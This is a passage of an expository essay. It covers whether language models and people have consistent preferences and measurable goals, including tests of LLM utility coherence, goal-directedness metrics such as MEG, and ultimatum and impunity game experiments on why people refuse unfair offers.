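Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers shows much. They took some of the same statements and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, producing 100 ladders with seven rungs. A ladder about religious freedom, for example, might start with people who can worship only in secret and end with people who can worship anywhere. They asked models to choose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements, repeating every question 20 times. If a model prefers higher rungs, its rate of choosing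 the ladder statement should never fall from one rung to the next, and a series of seven comparisons passes only if it never does.

When the models compared two rungs directly, their answers matched the intended order 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the series passed. The table gives the percentages for models that the researchers tested both with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and without it.

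| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models and hurt GLM-4.5. Larger models did not always do better. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both columns. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on statements about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text.

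We can't tell from these figures how often the models' preferences were circular. If a model chooses a ladder statement 95% of the time at one rung and 90% at the next, the series fails, even though the model prefers the ladder statement at both rungs. A drop from 60% to 40% would be a real reversal, but both cases count equally as failures in the pass rate. The researchers say the models mostly chose the same option nearly every time, so some of the drops were probably large.

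The measure can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it ignores the rungs and gives the same answer at all seven. This may have helped Opus 4.6. With reasoning on, it had the highest pass rate, but its choices also showed a statistically significant trend from lower to higher rungs less often than any other model's.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's more frequent choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The preferences were also strong in only 8 of those 36 cases, meaning that the model made each choice at least nine times out of ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

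### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, they asked the same question twice with the options in reverse order and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or called the options incomparable. For transitivity, they used sets of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent and letting the person die. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps to see whether the model switched only once. For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often.

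In the continuity and independence tests, the researchers told the model to maximize its monetary gain. High scores therefore show that a model can apply a goal consistently, but not that it has a consistent goal of its own. Without that instruction, in the researchers' later gambling tasks, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, still mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

The same model was less consistent about buying and selling. The highest price it would pay for small items such as mugs and notebooks averaged $7.89, but the lowest price it would accept for them averaged $5.17. If it acted on these answers, a trader could sell it an item and buy it back for about $2.70 less.

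Tak and colleagues also found that when drawing a red ball would win money, most models strongly preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with an unknown mixture. This preference doesn't necessarily violate expected utility, because a model that assigns less than a 50% probability to drawing red from the unknown urn should choose the known one. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would also have to test the choice with black as the winning color. Strictly preferring the known urn in both cases would violate expected utility, since it implies that red and black are each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, but their probabilities must add up to 100%.

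### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

One way to determine a model's beliefs is to ask for them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models information about patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the same information and asked what to do. Suppose a model assigns each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of being ill but chooses to treat only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

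This test doesn't assume which outcomes the model prefers, but it does limit what utility can depend on. Yamin and colleagues let utility depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the information the model received. They point out that without this limit, any behavior would fit expected-utility theory, for essentially the same reason as in Shah's construction.

The researchers found that models used information their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. An agent that acts at random and states random probabilities would pass this test, so they also checked whether a model's actions shifted in a consistent direction as its stated probability of disease rose.

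Other researchers treat a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs and use them to work out its utilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this with models that could accept or decline contracts after estimating their chances of success. Given those estimates, the models' decisions were approximately rational, and every utility function fitted to the decisions rose with profit. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) applies a similar method to medical decisions.

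Echenique and Saito's test wouldn't require asking a model for its probabilities, because it checks whether any beliefs and any utility function could jointly explain the choices. Andrews wrote in August 2026 that such tests of language models "appear not to exist". An experimenter could run one fairly easily by giving a model a budget, offering it tickets that pay out in different states, changing the prices many times and checking the resulting choices by computer. A model might fail even if its probabilities were consistent and its preferences transitive, since it might not combine the two when it decides.

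### What a perfect score would leave open

If a model passed all of these tests, its answers would fit some utility function, but that function might not describe what the model does when something depends on its choice. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

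The utility function might also change with the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role. This avoids counting differences between roles as inconsistency, but a perfect score then shows only that the model is consistent in that role.

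A perfect score also wouldn't show whether the model maximizes over acts or over policies. In Dembo and colleagues' experiment, a student's 50 answers form a policy, since the computer picks one round at random and pays only for that round. The policy's expected utility is the average of the expected utilities of the 50 choices. The student's answers don't affect the budgets, so the best policy is to make the best choice in every round. Someone maximizing over acts will therefore give answers as good as those of someone maximizing over policies, and the answers will be identical if each budget has a single best choice.

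The ten-dollar game is different because the proposer's offer can depend on the responder's policy. A model whose choices between lotteries are perfectly consistent could still accept or refuse a $2 offer.

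## Can simplicity or predictive accuracy separate real goals from invented ones?

Consistent choices always fit some utility function, but an observer may have invented that function after seeing the choices. One way to exclude invented goals is to attribute a goal to an agent only when this helps predict the agent's behavior.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard of this kind. Someone takes the intentional stance toward an object by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting its behavior from those. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett calls the object an intentional system if this is the most efficient way to predict what it does. It doesn't matter whether the object "really" has desires. A good chess program qualifies because its moves are much easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by working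 through its code.

### Two programs for a twitching robot

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez's reply to Shah, applies this standard to the twitching robot. We could predict the robot with a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or with one that models the whole world and picks whichever act maximizes the utility function that rationalizes the twitching. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so we have no reason to ascribe a goal to the robot.

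Fernandez says that attributing a goal to a system can make prediction more efficient in two ways, by saving the predictor time or by shortening the program that makes the predictions. The time saved depends on who is predicting. Shah replied that many people can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The length of the program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount.

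In the ten-dollar game with two possible offers, the responder's whole policy is two yes-or-no answers, and no description of a goal is shorter than that. If the offers run from $1 to $10, listing the replies takes ten yes-or-no answers, and the rule "refuse anything under $3" is shorter. The goal "get as much money as possible" takes longer to state than this rule because it needs an account of how proposers respond. The goal becomes worth stating when the responder also plays other games, because it predicts replies in those games and the $3 rule does not.

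### Goals and mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, so an observer has to decide which acts reflect the agent's goal and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which contains all its biases and turns any reward function into a policy. Even an observer who knows the whole policy can't work out the reward function, because for every reward function there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

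Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, might seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a reward function and planner. They describe three "degenerate" pairs, which here are applied to the refuser:

| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | It wants nothing and refuses $2 by rote |
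| 1 for each act in the policy, 0 for other acts | Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | It wants to refuse $2 for its own sake |
| −1 for each act in the policy, 0 for other acts | Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | It hates refusing $2 but always does what it hates |

The second pair is much like Shah's construction.

Each pair in the table is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for that pair. A few more lines turn the policy into any pair in the table.

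If a biased planner pursues money, we can also reverse the sign of its reward function and have the planner reverse it back before it does anything else. The new pair of planner and reward function produces the same behavior, and the program is barely longer. But under the new reward function, the agent's goal is to lose money, so anyone who used it to help the agent would do the opposite of what the agent wanted.

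Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which acts are mistakes. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will bid for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's goals would have to state how much of each bid was bias.

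This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if the agent really works that way, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. A similar argument would count against the laws of physics, since we could replace them with a single "law" that lists everything that happens. But the proof that the degenerate and mirror-image pairs are *nearly* as simple doesn't depend on the conjecture, and a difference of a few lines of code is a poor reason to conclude that someone wants money rather than poverty.

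All these pairs produce the same policy, so they make the same predictions while that policy stays fixed. Their predictions differ if the agent gets better at planning. Better planning should lead a refuser that wants money to accept $2 from proposers who can't tell what its policy is, but it should change nothing if the agent refuses by rote.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. The planner in the table's second pair is slow because it checks every possible act against the policy, but a programmer can add a shortcut that runs the policy once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could get around this by splitting the possible situations into two groups and using the first pair in one and the second pair in the other.

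Assumptions about what agents want or what mistakes they make do help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. A common one is that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This excludes the mirror-image pair, whose planner reliably does badly. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and an observer who assumes that mistakes are random will take the repeated ones for preferences.

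We could also look at how the agent decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. She would lose only if Bob had four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites but lead to the same act. If Alice were a program, her code might show which estimate she used and whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is high or low. This would reveal her goal only if the names in the code meant what they seem to mean.

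### Comparing ways to generate a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, assume several methods of generating policies and compare how probable a policy is under each. One method draws a policy at random from all possible policies. Another draws a reward function at random and takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A third does the same with reward functions that give rewards in only some situations, which favors policies that look far ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under a more goal-based method divided by its probability under a less goal-based one. To estimate this ratio, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If both methods were equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives the goal-based one a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

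We can calculate this ratio exactly for the ten-dollar game. We draw random utilities for ending up with $0, $2 and $5, so that all six rankings are equally likely, and find the best policy for each draw, breaking ties at random. We then divide the probability of getting a given policy this way by 1/4, the chance of drawing it from the four possible ones.

| Responder's policy | Ratio if the responder chooses acts | Ratio if it chooses a visible policy |
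|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Refuse only $2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Refuse only $5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Refuse both | 1.33 | 1.33 |

For a responder that chooses acts, refusing only $2 is best under one of the six rankings, the one that puts $5 first, $0 second and $2 last. If the proposer can see the policy, refusing only $2 gets the responder $5, so it is best whenever $5 ranks first. This responder therefore looks goal-directed when we treat it as choosing policies, but not when we treat it as choosing acts. Refusing both offers scores well at both levels because some of the random utility functions rank $0 first. If we drew random utilities for whole histories instead, every policy would have a ratio of 1.

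Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four possible acts. The best clue that a policy came from a reward function was how it handled acts that leave the agent in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and reached more states.

Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on a single random token, which Xu and Rivera treated as similar to a sparse reward. A classifier could tell these copies apart from their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the type of feedback detectably affects a model's internal activity, but not that feedback on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed.

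Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, found no such trace in a simpler experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, although they concede that the classifiers could be at fault.

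### Scoring a noisy maximizer

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a more direct measure of how well a goal predicts behavior. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start with a utility function and find the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. For a single choice, these policies are noisy maximizers, which choose each act with a probability proportional to exp(β × the act's expected utility). At β = 0, the choice is completely random. As β rises, the best act becomes more likely, and when β is negative, the worst act is most likely.

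The score for an agent with *n* available acts is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log(probability that the noisy maximizer assigns to the agent's act) − log(1/*n*)].

The second term subtracts the score of a random guess. If the agent makes several choices in a row, the scores add up.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese has utility 1 and no cheese has utility −1, the noisy maximizer that best predicts the mouse has β = log 2 and also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. It assigns the mouse's choices an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess scores log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice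 between two acts.

The score measures the strength of the evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese and not moving at random. With a score of 0.19, each choice multiplies the odds that it is pursuing cheese by about 1.2 on average, so after 20 choices they are roughly 47 times higher. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller β compensates. An agent always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly.

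### Falling off cliffs

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it upward. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The researchers calculated one score using these points and another using a neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behavior.

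In one experiment, the agent chose a random act some fraction of the time. With 10% random acts, the score was 2.4 for the actual points and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9.

In the other experiment, the agent always played optimally, but the researchers made the goal wider and therefore easier to reach:

| Width of the goal | Score for the actual points | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
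|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

(The best-fitting function should never score lower than the actual points if the network can represent them, but the search can miss the best function, as it seems to have done in the first row.)

An optimal agent with a wide goal heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true utility function does. Choosing the goal with the highest predictive accuracy therefore means choosing the wrong goal in this case. The researchers knew the wide goal was the true one because they had computed the agent's policy to be optimal for it.

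The score in the first experiment depends heavily on the kind of mistake assumed. An optimal agent scored 37.8 for the actual points, but making 10% of its acts random cut the score to 2.4. This is probably because a noisy maximizer rarely makes a serious mistake, such as walking off the cliff, whereas a random act may be a serious mistake or a minor one. An agent with the right goal can therefore get a low score because its mistakes differ from the kind assumed.

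### Separating goals from ability

MEG also gives a low score to an agent that tries hard but lacks the skill to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) adjust for ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They divide how much better than chance an agent does by how much better than chance it could do with the skills it has. For example, suppose two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower, and a model has the skills to build a 17 cm one. If it builds a 16.5 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

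They estimated each model's skills by testing it separately on parts of the task. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped somewhat. But the researchers told the models what to aim for, so the results show how fully the models used their abilities, not what goals they had.

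Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid. When they added a key but no door to open with it, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Getting the key might have been one of the model's goals, or the model might have mistakenly treated a key as necessary. Both explanations fit the same moves, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

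Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to decode the model's internal activity. From this they recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A map like this could help show whether a wrong turn came from a wrong belief.

Beliefs also matter for predicting what an agent will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that chooses treatments for patients and correctly predicts the effects of each one. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the disease works fit everything the AI has seen and done, but they imply different best treatments for these patients. An observer who knows exactly what the AI is maximizing still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

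### What the score leaves to the observer

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables the utility function may include. If these include the agent's own acts, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score. They therefore suggest excluding the agent's acts or penalizing complicated utility functions.

Leaving acts out of the utility function isn't always enough. In the ten-dollar game, suppose utility depends only on the offer and how much money the responder ends up with. Anyone who knows both can work out the reply, so all four policies get the highest score again. Even utility that depends only on the final sum can fit any of the four policies, unless we also require that more money is better.

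Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask, for example, whether a tennis player's goal is to win or to win within a certain time. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency, arguing that it depends on a reference frame, which includes a boundary around the agent and a principle for deciding what counts as pursuing a goal. But speed also depends on a reference frame, and we can measure it perfectly well once we have chosen one. A MEG score can be just as definite if the observer fixes the utility function and the options in advance. (A general definition is still missing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, asks for a precise definition of "goal" that would let us measure an AI system's goals.)

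The observer has to decide, among other things, whether the options are acts or policies. Suppose the proposer can see the responder's policy, utility is money, and the responder always accepts $5. Refusing $2 is then the better policy, but if the proposer offers $2 anyway, refusing is the worse act. Each level has two options, so the maximum score is 0.69 at both levels.

| Responder | Score at the act level | Score at the policy level |
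|---|---|---|
| Refuses $2 | 0.69, as a minimizer of money | 0.69, as a maximizer of money |
| Accepts $2 | 0.69, as a maximizer of money | 0.69, as a minimizer of money |

Because the scores are all equal, we can't use them to decide which level is right. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. The refuser would then score −0.69 at the act level and 0.69 at the policy level, and the responder that accepts $2 would score the reverse. An observer who always picked the level with the positive score would still call both maximizers.

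More varied evidence narrows the options a little. Suppose an experimenter offers $2 and $5 equally often, whatever the responder's policy. The refuser then scores only 0.08 per choice at the act level, because no single β fits both turning down $2 and taking $5. Its policy now earns an average of $2.50 per offer, while accepting everything earns $3.50. But if the choice is between these two policies, the refuser again scores 0.69 at the policy level, this time as a minimizer of money.

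## How can evidence show the level at which maximizing happens?

A responder that turns down $2 may have chosen a policy, may dislike unfair splits, or may follow a rule that a company selected. All three kinds of responder behave alike under fixed conditions but should differ when conditions change, so an experimenter can distinguish them by changing a condition and observing what adapts and how fast.

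In the ten-dollar game, observability is the most useful thing to change. If proposers who can't see the policy always offer $2, refusing $2 pays only when observability is above 0.4. If observability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the experimenter tells everyone, a refuser's average earnings drop from $3 to $1, while a responder that accepts everything still earns $2.

- A responder that chooses its policy to earn money starts to accept $2 as soon as it believes the news. (So does an updateless responder, because its policy can contain one reply for "0.6" and another for "0.2".)
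- A responder with a selected disposition goes on refusing, but its kind becomes rarer. If each kind multiplies in proportion to its earnings, the number of refusers per accepter halves every generation. A population with nine refusers for every accepter would have more accepters than refusers after four generations.
- A responder with a taste for fairness also goes on refusing, but gives in when refusing costs too much. If avoiding a lopsided split is worth $3 to it, it will take the $2 once the experimenter adds a bonus of more than $1 for accepting.

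The bare claim that some utility function fits the responder's behavior predicts none of this.

Changing the bonus alone wouldn't distinguish a taste for fairness from policy choice. When observability is 0.6, the refusing policy earns $3, so a responder that chooses policies would also switch once the bonus exceeded $1. The experimenter has to change observability as well. Following individuals also matters, because either slow learning by responders or the dying out of refusers could make the overall refusal rate fall gradually.

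Two of these explanations can be true at once. Selection may have produced a taste for fairness. The taste would then explain why a particular responder refuses, and selection would explain why so many responders have the taste.

### What counts as adapting?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a formal test. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

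Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left.

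Some changes are uninformative because they leave the best action the same. If the mouse slipped 40% of the time, going right would still be better, so a mouse that kept going right might or might not be pursuing cheese. Lowering observability from 0.9 to 0.5 in the ten-dollar game would be uninformative for the same reason. Timing also matters, and Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that happen before a system settles on its policy from changes that happen afterwards, when it can no longer adapt.

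The test gives different results for a system and for the process that made it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. So the thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished policy usually won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment.

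We can tell selection from policy choice by changing observability. If a company picked a program that refuses anything under $3, the change will not affect the program's replies, but it should affect which program the company picks next time. The observer still has to decide whether to test the program alone or the program and company together. That decision can't be used to explain away a failed prediction, because the two options lead to different predictions.

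A program could pass one such test by following a fixed rule like "accept $2 if observability is below 0.4". The experimenter can check for this by changing something else. If half of the proposers who can't see the policy offer $5 anyway, the threshold falls to 0.25. A responder that maximizes its earnings over policies should then refuse $2 at an observability of 0.3, while a program following the fixed rule would still accept it.

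### Models in which money selects preferences

The selection claim requires an explanation of how a disposition to forgo material payoffs could spread. Economists have built several models in which people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences become common. The models differ mostly in what people can observe about one another.

A simplified version of Frank's 1987 model of trust uses the prisoner's dilemma from Gauthier's argument. Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Honest people always cooperate and dishonest people always defect. If nobody can tell them apart, dishonest people earn a dollar more on average, whatever the proportion of honest people, and honesty dies out. If people can see who is honest, honest people pair up and earn $3 each, while dishonest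 people can pair only with one another and earn $1 each.

Now suppose that checking whether a partner is honest costs 50 cents, so that honest people who check earn $2.50. The population settles at five-sixths honest. Above that share, honest people don't check, because they average more than $2.50 with a random partner, and dishonest people gain ground. Below it, honest people check, and dishonest people lose ground. If checking cost a dollar, only two-thirds would be honest. In this model, then, the share of honest people depends on how much it costs to recognize them.

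In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari gave such models a general form that economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. Players do whatever is best according to their own preferences, and preferences spread if the players who have them earn more. Huck and Oechssler (1998) report in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* that Güth and Yaari assumed players can recognize one another's preferences. In the ultimatum game, proposers would then make a fair offer to anyone who would take revenge for a low one. Vengeful responders would do well because they would rarely have to take revenge. Güth (1995) used the approach in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* to explain why people retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the harm.

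Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002; journal version 2007) give the most general result in *What to Maximize If You Must*. In their model, a player maximizes its actual payoff plus a "disposition", an extra term that might represent altruism, spite or concern for status. They prove that if players can see one another's preferences, then in almost every game and for almost every kind of disposition, some amount of it raises the player's actual payoff. Selection therefore won't produce a population of pure payoff maximizers.

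This is because a small departure from the best act lowers a player's payoff very little, but other players' reactions to it can raise that payoff by much more. For example, suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of $12 minus a dollar for every unit they make in total. If both maximize profit, each makes 4 units and earns $16. Now suppose one manager acts as if each unit were worth an extra dollar. If the rival can see this, the manager's firm makes 4⅔ units, the rival cuts back to 3⅔, and the manager's firm earns $17.11. If the rival can't see it and keeps making 4 units, the manager's firm makes 4½ and earns only $15.75.

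This theorem applies to choices that can vary smoothly, such as how much to produce. It doesn't cover the ten-dollar game, where a slight dislike of lopsided splits makes no difference. A responder that would give up only 10 cents to avoid such a split still accepts $2. Heifetz and colleagues have no general theorem for preferences that others see imperfectly, but in one example they show that dispositions usually survive when rivals see them only some of the time, see them with errors, or have to rely on costly signals.

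Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, modelled players who meet at random to play a two-person game and see each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. If preferences are visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could earn more by changing only their own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is therefore unstable when preferences are visible and the only stable outcome when they are hidden.

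Visibility makes mutual defection unstable because newcomers can cooperate with one another while defecting against everyone else. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes this kind of invasion and points out that the case for unselfish preferences weakens if evolution can also produce strategies that don't maximize a fixed preference. But such strategies may be harder to learn and carry out.

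Dekel and colleagues found that some equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden can become unstable even if players only rarely learn each other's preferences exactly. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that these equilibria stay stable if players get a signal that is almost uninformative, however often they get it. An experimenter who measures observability should therefore report whether a few proposers know responders' preferences exactly or every proposer has slight information about them.

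### Can hidden revenge pay?

Huck and Oechssler found an exception to the rule that commitment works only when others can observe it. They doubted that players usually know who is vengeful, since every responder would like to seem vengeful. In their model, players know how many vengeful people are in their group but not who they are. Everyone plays a small ultimatum game with everyone else, once as proposer and once as responder.

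Suppose all proposers offer $2 out of $10. In a group of *N* players, a vengeful player gives up $2 in each of *N* − 1 games as a responder. But it earns $8 more as a proposer than an accepter does, because an accepter can't play against itself and so meets one fewer accepter. Vengeful players therefore earn more than accepters if 2(*N* − 1) is less than 8, which is true in groups of up to four. If the low offer were 10 cents, they would earn more in groups of up to 99. Huck and Oechssler prove that when groups stay below the critical size, proposers almost always make fair offers in the long run, however large the whole population is.

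Revenge is advantageous here because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the avenger. So if refusers don't become rarer when observability falls, that counts against the selection claim only in groups large enough to make this advantage negligible.

The theorems themselves can't be refuted by experiments, but the claim that one of these models describes a real population can be.

| Model | What players can see | Evidence against it as an explanation |
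|---|---|---|
| Frank | Honesty, if they check | Honest people hold their own where nobody can pick them out |
| Güth and Yaari | Each other's preferences | Players recognize avengers but treat them no better |
| Heifetz and colleagues | Each other's preferences | Pure payoff maximizers take over in many different games with visible preferences |
| Dekel and colleagues | Preferences always, never or sometimes | Inefficient outcomes last when preferences are visible, or outcomes that aren't equilibria last when they are hidden |
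| Huck and Oechssler | The mix of types in the group | Vengeful players die out in small groups |

Collecting this evidence from human populations would take generations. A quicker test is whether people keep refusing offers when refusing can't bring them better ones.

### Refusing when it achieves nothing

In an anonymous ultimatum game that won't be repeated, refusing can't earn the responder a better offer, but it still punishes the proposer. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues removed that punishment in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) by using the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing and the proposer still keeps their own share. In the private version, the proposer never learns that the responder refused.

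A responder who chooses policies to earn money should accept unfair offers in the impunity game and its private version. So should one who dislikes inequality, since refusing 200 yen while the proposer keeps 800 widens the gap from 600 yen to 800. Yet 30–40% of responders refused them in the impunity game, and about as many did in the private version, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger or moral disgust commits people to refusing, whatever the immediate consequences. As in Frank's account of blushing, the emotion would benefit people through their reputations.

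Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, raised another possibility, that some of Yamagishi's participants refused unfair offers in order to look principled. These participants had handed their sealed decisions to an experimenter who later returned the envelopes, so they may have felt that someone knew what they had chosen.

Ma and colleagues gave 427 students envelopes containing the money on offer. Each student went into a cubicle, took the money or left it in the envelope, and dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. For some students, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. When nobody watched and the proposer wouldn't find out, 31.3% still refused 2 yuan out of 10. With an experimenter watching, 58.3% refused.

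So concern about appearances may explain many of the refusals, but not all of them. Anger is one possible explanation for the rest, but there are others. In an unpaid questionnaire about other splits, 7.6% of students in the fully private condition said they would refuse an even split, and 26.1% said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10. Some of them may have been careless or reluctant to take the money at all. Some students may also have suspected that the proposers were fictitious, which they were.

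In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) used real proposers, who could offer an even split or keep 80% without knowing whether the responder was playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game. Unfair offers were therefore about equally common in both. Players met at random in 48 games, and proposers learned only their total score at the end, so responders couldn't build a reputation or send a message by refusing.

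| Experiment | Refusals in the ultimatum game | Refusals when the proposer keeps the money and finds out | Refusals when the proposer keeps the money and doesn't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | 60–70% | 30–40% | About the same |
| Ma and colleagues, experimenter watching | – | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, nobody watching | – | 52.6% | 31.3% |
| Buskens and colleagues | 33.3% | – | 6.5% |

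Buskens and colleagues also asked people how they felt and measured their facial muscle activity. Responders reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they hardly ever refused, than in the ultimatum game. Frowning didn't predict refusal either. This is strong evidence that anger alone doesn't make most people refuse.

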